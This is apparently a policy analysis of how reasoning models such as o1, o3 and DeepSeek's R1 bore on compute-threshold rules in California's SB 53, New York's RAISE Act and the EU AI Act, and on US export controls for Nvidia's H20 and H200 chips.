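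Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a compromise that would preserve much of a threshold's value. Training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring a developer under the law, and the law's duties would then cover everything the developer does. If OpenAI had trained one such model, the law would also have applied to o1-mini, and Anthropic could not avoid the law by keeping most of its models small. A company whose only notable product was a model like R1 would still be exempt. To cover that company, legislators would have to lower the threshold until it also covered many startups, or rely on governments and outside researchers to test the model after its release.

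## What lawmakers did about compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly kept training-compute thresholds. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a federal threshold applied in the United States, the European Union had enacted another, and SB 1047 would have added a third in California. President Trump has since revoked the federal threshold. SB 1047 was vetoed, but California passed a new law in 2025 with the same number. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The clearest change in the American wording is that California now explicitly counts reinforcement learning (RL). o3 appears in the legislative record, but it affected the content of required disclosures more than the choice of companies covered.

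### The federal threshold

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the requirement to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, before o1-preview came out, because it thought the order hindered innovation. OpenAI's announcement of o3 a month before the repeal was a coincidence. Congress had not passed a replacement by September 2026, and the states took the lead in legislating.

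### The California Report's advice

Bommasani and colleagues devoted a chapter of their June 2025 report for Governor Newsom to thresholds. They sorted the options by what a regulator would measure, and gave an example of each from another field:

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | Their view for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable, if the measure ignores how the AI industry works |
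| The cost of the model, such as its training compute | Some plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Not to be used alone |
| The model's abilities, as tests measure them | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but nobody has settled which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | Large online platforms face extra duties in the EU | Promising, but developers of open models may not know the figure |

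Bommasani and colleagues started from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the law, so a law against misuse of dangerous abilities would sort models by tests of those abilities. They also asked when a regulator could know the figure used for a threshold, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They warned that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as had happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

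Training compute does well on the first two of these practical questions, because developers can estimate it before training and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. It is harder for outsiders to check. They can repeat a capability test, but to confirm a compute figure they may need to monitor the computers the developer uses, as data center operators can. Its main weakness is that it predicts risk poorly. The report lists three familiar reasons, including improvements in algorithms, and two recent developments that make the problem worse: the shift of compute from training to answering, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data.

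Reasoning models therefore influenced the advice, but they added to a case that was already strong. The threshold chapter does not name o1 or o3, though an earlier chapter uses them and DeepSeek's R1 to illustrate the shift to test-time compute. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a first filter, and they wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the number. Heim and Koessler had proposed something close to this first filter before o1.

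The report cited DeepSeek as evidence against thresholds based on company size, since a small company had built a hugely influential model. A month later, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies based on their spending on AI research, which is not the kind of generic measure the report had warned about.

### Who falls under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines its scope in stages:

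- A **frontier model** is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A **frontier developer** has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.
- A **large frontier developer** also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

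The compute total covers the first training run and any later work that materially changes the model, and the statute names both fine-tuning and RL. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, interprets the threshold the same way. The statute therefore removes the ambiguity about RL in SB 1047 and the executive order. A company that pretrained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and then used 10^26 for RL would now clearly exceed the threshold.

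The statute does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and RL, and another 10^25 to have an older model generate training data. The total exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. A regulator could argue that generating the data was part of training, but the developer would have a reasonable case that it was not.

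In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quoted the California Report's doubts about compute and announced the addition of a $100 million revenue test to the existing compute threshold "in response to these concerns". The addition does not address those concerns very well. A developer has to meet both conditions, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies with the heavier duties, and it does not cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train. The test does serve the committee's other stated aim of sparing startups.

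Before the final vote, legislators narrowed the bill again to meet objections from its opponents. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the changes. Legislators raised the revenue test to $500 million, with lighter duties for frontier developers below it, and removed all models below the compute threshold from the bill.

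That last change matters most for small reasoning models. Under the July version, a company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations came under the law, which then also covered its other general-purpose models. The company could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided. This was close to the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan mentioned. The enacted version exempts a company's small models from the safety framework and the release reports, however capable they are. It encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving them.

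Legislators also weakened the mechanism for keeping the definitions current. The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to change anything. The department may recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities, but the statute directs it to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These preferences are close to the California Report's practical questions. Compute is simpler than capability tests and easier to apply before training, but outsiders may find a capability test easier to verify because they can rerun it.

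The legislature knew the law would leave gaps. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### o3 in the committee's analyses

Both committee analyses name o3 and R1 among their examples of frontier models. They also present o3 as a sign that human-level AI may not be far off, citing its strong results in programming, abstract reasoning and science. The description closely resembles Bengio's January note to governments, but Bengio was writing about o3-preview. The "recently released" o3 that the committee described scored much lower than o3-preview on the best-known test of abstract reasoning.

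In the same passage, the committee wrote that progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning spending more on training, and that frontier models are therefore generally those that take the most compute to train. The committee named R1 as a frontier model, but the bill would not have treated it as one, because its training used less than 4% of the bill's compute threshold.

o3's best-documented effect was on another part of the bill. In July, the committee quoted two of the company warnings in the California Report, OpenAI's about o3 and biological threats and Google's about cyberattacks. It observed that both companies judged danger by whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to make developers disclose such thresholds. The enacted law keeps a version of this: a large frontier developer must describe how it defines and assesses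 the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. o3 was thus part of the reason that California's law deals with capabilities at all, but a company reaches that duty only after passing the compute and revenue tests.

It is much less clear that o1 or o3 led legislators to count RL compute. The committee's discussions of scope do not explain why RL is in the definition. California's legislators had also been thinking about post-training before o1 came out. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning and, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined "post-training modification" as changing a covered model's capabilities "by any means". SB 53's drafters may have added RL because of reasoning models, or simply to complete a list.

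There is better evidence that reasoning models helped the general case for passing a law. The legislature wrote in its findings that the California Report reflects advances in capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. The report had used o1, o3 and R1 to show that capabilities were improving rapidly.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million.

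The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July comparison of the two bills that New York's bill gave no official the power to change the definition of a large developer. California's final law does not either, though it requires an annual review. The New York amendments look like an attempt to give companies similar rules in both states, which is enough to explain the shared threshold and has nothing to do with reasoning models.

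### What counts in the European Union

The EU set its basic rule for counting compute before o1 was released, in the preamble to the AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how to do the calculation. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

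A developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its weights. The Commission gives these examples:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
| --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training the larger model from which the developer distills the new one |
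| | Training a separate model that scores answers during RL |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it |

RL itself is not on the list, but it updates a model's weights, so it falls under the general rule. The compute used to generate a model's attempts during RL should count too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

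These rules settle most of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about what belongs in the total, but they do not cover a stretch of training that fails and has to be restarted from an earlier point.

The Commission's guidelines also define when a model is new. They treat everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as part of the life of the same model. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's pretrained model, as the loss figures suggest, then o1 is a later stage of GPT-4o despite its new name, and the compute used for its RL counts toward the same running total. The developer must keep monitoring that total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will do so.

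The rule is looser when one company modifies another's model. The modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly. Judging by R1, much less compute can be enough. DeepSeek pretrained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the cutoff would be about 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage used 6 × 10^23. Another company could have given V3 the same training, roughly doubled its score on a hard mathematics exam, and stayed below the cutoff. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission has said it may revise its approach.

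The AI Act also has a capability test. Legally, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. But the Commission has yet to specify how to measure these capabilities, and a footnote in the guidelines makes clear that for now only compute obliges a developer to notify the Commission. A model that reached the frontier with less compute would not trigger this requirement, so the Commission would have to notice it some other way before using its power to designate it.

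EU policy addresses test-time compute through the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities, and gives adjusting test-time compute as one way to do so. This takes account of the effect that more test-time compute had on o3-preview's performance, but it applies only to models the law already treats as posing systemic risk.

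### Pressure to raise the EU's threshold

The main pressure to change the EU's threshold has come from people who think it covers too many models. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, without a new law, and planned to brief governments that September.

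An internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026 appears to include a review of the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes the list, puts systemic-risk criteria among the work the Commission had made less urgent. If that summary is right, the Commission planned to review the threshold before working out alternatives to it.

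In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in September, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compared the EU, American and British approaches. By then the Commission had also gained the power to fine developers who did not comply.

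Raising the compute threshold would address the complaint that it catches ordinary models. But it would worsen the problem that critics used o1 to illustrate, because more of the capable models trained with little compute would fall below the threshold.

### Two models that test the rules

o1-mini is a good test of whether these rules can catch a small reasoning model. The other useful case is a leading model of 2026 trained with less than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic has said most of its models that year were. The table assumes 5 × 10^25 for that model, including RL, and about 9 × 10^24 for o1-mini's pretraining, the rough estimate from Microsoft's unconfirmed figure for its size.

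| Rule | o1-mini | 2026 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the line | Below the line |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | In scope if OpenAI had a larger model above the line | In scope if its developer had a larger model above the line |
| SB 53 as enacted | Below the line | Below the line |
| EU AI Act | Too close to call | Above the line |

o1-mini's position in the EU depends on details that only OpenAI knows. If its RL took as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for R1, the total rises to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Now suppose that o1 wrote a trillion tokens of o1-mini's training data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 300 billion parameters would need 6 × 10^23 operations. Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data these count, and the total becomes 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission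 accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30%, so OpenAI could probably defend either answer.

The practical stakes for o1-mini itself are low because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A similar model released today that fell below the systemic-risk threshold would still count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission normally applies that label to models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer would have to meet documentation and copyright requirements but would not have to assess systemic risks.

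For the 2026 model, the EU does better than California only because its threshold is ten times lower. Counting RL makes no difference in California because the assumed total already includes it. The revenue test makes no difference either, because a company has to meet the compute test first. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its largest models exceeded 10^26 operations. If they did, SB 53 applies to the company and those models, but not to its other models. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were.

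### Capability-based rules in late 2026

Researchers and companies now broadly agree that training compute is not enough by itself, but they differ on what to add. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how people run models, to account for test-time compute. Of the 20 controls he examined, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own model, and someone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. His approach would work best with cooperative companies, which are also the easiest to regulate in other ways.

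In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" with common tests and independent assessments (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would apply to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, but not to startups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act and would keep backing state laws until Congress acted.

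OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane wrote in his essay that the company had reconsidered some of them "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He was referring to models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, and did not mention o1 or o3.

A strong argument for a capability trigger is that it could catch both of the test cases above. But as the California Report pointed out, a regulator learns what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, and only if people agree on the tests. Lehane did not name a score or an ability that would bring a laboratory under the law. He also kept a test of company size by limiting the rules to well-resourced companies, which could exempt the next DeepSeek. Even the EU, which wrote a capability standard into law, still depends on compute to find the models that meet it.

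Two of the bills that OpenAI endorsed would help with the testing problem, because a capability threshold would be easier to enforce if the state could send a model to a tester it trusted. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom when Lehane wrote.

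California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. When legislators set the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2025, the committee advising them cited projections that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year fell below the threshold. This gives the department a much more direct reason to reconsider the number than o1 gave the legislature.

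## Reasoning models in the debate over chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, hoping to slow the development of models there. When a Chinese company released a model that matched o1 in January 2025, some analysts concluded that the controls had failed. Others thought the government should extend the controls to chips China could still buy, because reasoning models had made those chips more valuable.

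### Ball's forecast and the reaction to R1

In *An Extraordinary Alien*, Dean Ball expected a Chinese company to produce a model like o1 "within a few months, and perhaps sooner". He reasoned that OpenAI's method relied on reinforcement learning, that researchers in China and elsewhere were already working on it, and that it would eventually be publicly understood. He warned that policies were unlikely to work if they assumed the United States could keep advanced models from its adversaries. Ball did not discuss chip exports, and he thought American companies would probably keep offering the best models. But his warning applies to chip controls if their purpose is to deny China a particular level of capability.

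DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some American commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". In *Novus Ordo Seclorum*, Ball (2025) wrote that R1 had not especially shocked him but he had not anticipated the panic. People asked whether DeepSeek had smuggled chips or stolen American technology, and whether compute still mattered.

Arguments against the controls appeared within days. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power, while American chipmakers lost sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a second camp, which pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. This camp saw R1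 as a reason to extend the controls to less advanced chips that are good at running models.

Much of the alarm came from the low published cost of training V3, the pretrained model R1 was built on. Gregory Allen pointed out in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that this figure left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, so R1 is poor evidence that a company can reach the frontier without many chips.

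### Amodei's case for tighter controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agreed with Ball about what DeepSeek had achieved. Both thought V3's efficiency was roughly on trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 about a factor of two worse than those models on the same scale, so a cost one-eighth as high was unremarkable.

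He was even less impressed by R1, because RL was still cheap enough for several companies to build good reasoning models. He expected this to end quickly as companies spent more on RL.

Amodei concluded that the controls mattered more than before. In his view, companies respond to better methods by spending the same money or more to train a better model, so each new method is worth most to whoever has the most chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China did not, the United States and its allies might use AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

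He also argued that R1 had not really tested the controls. DeepSeek reportedly used a mix of three Nvidia chips: H100s, which the United States had always banned and which must have been smuggled; H800s, which were legal until October 2023; and H20s, which were still legal. Smugglers might hide tens of thousands of chips, he wrote, but would struggle to hide a million. He wanted the government to ban the H20 too.

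Amodei had a commercial interest in export controls, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. His argument is also hard to refute with a single Chinese success, which anyone can blame on controls that came too late. However, his forecast that few companies could keep up as reinforcement learning became more expensive can be checked against the models of 2026.

### Why long chains of thought need memory

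According to Allen, the early controls limited a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the rules, with a weak processor but a lot of fast memory. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala explains why this combination suits reasoning models.

A chip running a language model has to hold the model's weights in memory. It also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every previous token so the chip doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with each token the model generates.

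The chip can process a user's question all at once because the whole text is there from the start, but it has to write the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip moves the weights and the entire cache from memory to the processor, then does little arithmetic with them. A longer chain of thought therefore means moving more data. Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

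Operators normally serve many users at once, so that the chip moves the model's weights once for all of them instead of once for each. But each user's answer needs its own cache, and long chains of thought make these caches so large that a few users fill the memory.

The example below applies Somala's figures for the two chips to a hypothetical model. The model's weights take up 40 gigabytes (GB), and a chain of 50,000 tokens needs a 25 GB cache.

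| | H100 (banned) | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |
| Memory left for caches | 40 GB | 56 GB |
| Full-length chains it can hold | 1 | 2 |
| Data moved per step, near the end | 65 GB | 90 GB |
| Time per step | 19 milliseconds | 22.5 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second, all chains together | 52 | 89 |

The H20 generates about 70% more text here, mostly because it has just enough memory to run a second chain. If each chip ran only one chain, the H20's advantage would shrink to 18%, which is the difference in memory bandwidth. That is close to the 20% advantage Somala reports for the real chips.

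The result reverses for short answers. Both chips could hold more than a hundred small caches, each movement of the weights would serve all those users, and the H20's weak processor would become the bottleneck. DeepSeek also invented a technique that shrinks the cache by more than 90%, which Somala acknowledges helps the most advanced chips most on short and medium-length tasks. The H20's advantage is therefore limited to long outputs, the kind that reasoning models and AI agents produce.

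Memory also matters in training a reasoning model, because generating attempts during reinforcement learning places the same kind of demands on a chip as answering users. A chip that regulators had classed as too weak for serious training could therefore do a growing share of that training.

Somala's broader claim, that China might end up with more capacity to run models than the United States, is less convincing. In his example, China has one-fifteenth of the hardware but runs its models thirty times as efficiently, which gives it twice the output. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to make similar savings soon. If both countries make the same efficiency gains, China would still have less capacity because it has fewer chips.

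### The H20 decisions of 2025

By April 2025, China already had roughly a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for $16 billion. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, called for the US government to block the order. It argued that the export controls were written when running models was a small part of frontier development, and that o1 and R1 had changed this. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the chip features that regulators measure.

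IFP also gave the government a legal argument unrelated to reasoning models. An existing rule prohibited exports of chips like the H20 for use in a Chinese supercomputer. To stay below the rule's limit, the buyers would have had to spread their H20s over about 500 data centers, each with fewer than 2,700 chips, which IFP considered very unlikely.

The Trump administration had reportedly paused plans for new H20 restrictions after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*. It restricted the chip later in April, and Nvidia disclosed that the government had cited the supercomputer rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the decision because the H20 was useful for reinforcement learning and test-time compute, a reason the government had not given. ECIPE's *Nvidia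 in Chinese Market* suggests that DeepSeek "likely added the pressure".

Nvidia's response is the best sign that officials had accepted at least part of the argument about memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* cites a Reuters report that the company planned a version of the chip with less memory to meet the new limits, which the government had not published. A limit on processing power alone would not have required that change.

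In July, three months after the ban, the administration said it would approve licenses for the H20. The argument about reasoning models had not weakened since April. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the reversal to bargaining over tariffs.

### The H200 and remote access

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, this chip has more than six times the H20's processing power, so the decision went well beyond restoring H20 sales.

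The detailed policy, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would now consider each application individually instead of presuming that it should refuse. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

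The rule set limits on processing power and, as IFP had proposed, on memory bandwidth. But the bandwidth limit was 6,500 GB per second, well above the H20's 4,000, and it helped define which chips could get easier treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation for the policy refers to American technological superiority and leadership in AI, and does not mention reasoning models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the bureau's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

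Few H200s reached China. By 11 May, the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was also holding back purchases. It let in a limited number that August, by which time Chinese-made chips dominated its market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

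By then, attention had moved to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the government was investigating possible export violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia.

A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. The limit equals just over 570 chips of the most powerful kind covered by the January policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the growth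 of cloud computing as the reason for the rule, again without mentioning reasoning models.

Whatever its motive, the rule would help limit Chinese companies' use of reasoning models, because a company can run a long chain of thought on rented chips as well as on its own. But the rule measures processing power, not memory bandwidth, and it does not cover the chip categories in which IFP had placed the H20.

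### What the gap in 2026 supports

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October estimate put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind. These are different measures, but neither suggests that China has fallen far behind since R1 appeared four months after o1-preview.

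Ball's inference has therefore held up better than Amodei's on whether controls can keep a given capability from China for long. Amodei expected reasoning models to become so expensive that most companies could not keep up, but a Chinese company was still close to the frontier almost two years later. Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. Amazon can buy chips that Chinese companies cannot, so chip access does not seem to have decided which company built the better open model.

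The gap between American and Chinese models is much weaker evidence that the controls had no effect. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip, and DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's main problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The United States also never kept the policy Amodei wanted in place for long. It allowed H20 sales until April 2025, agreed to allow them again in July, and left remote access largely open until November 2026. Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by training on the output of American models, which would require fewer chips than making the same advances independently.

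A gap in test scores also doesn't show how much work a country can do with its models. The longer a model reasons, the fewer tasks a fixed stock of chips can handle. China could match an American model on a benchmark and still be unable to run its own for as many researchers, companies or soldiers. This is the strongest argument for controlling inference chips, since limiting the number of chips limits the number of tasks even after the training method has spread. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests it considered dependence on American suppliers a greater problem than a temporary shortage of computing capacity.
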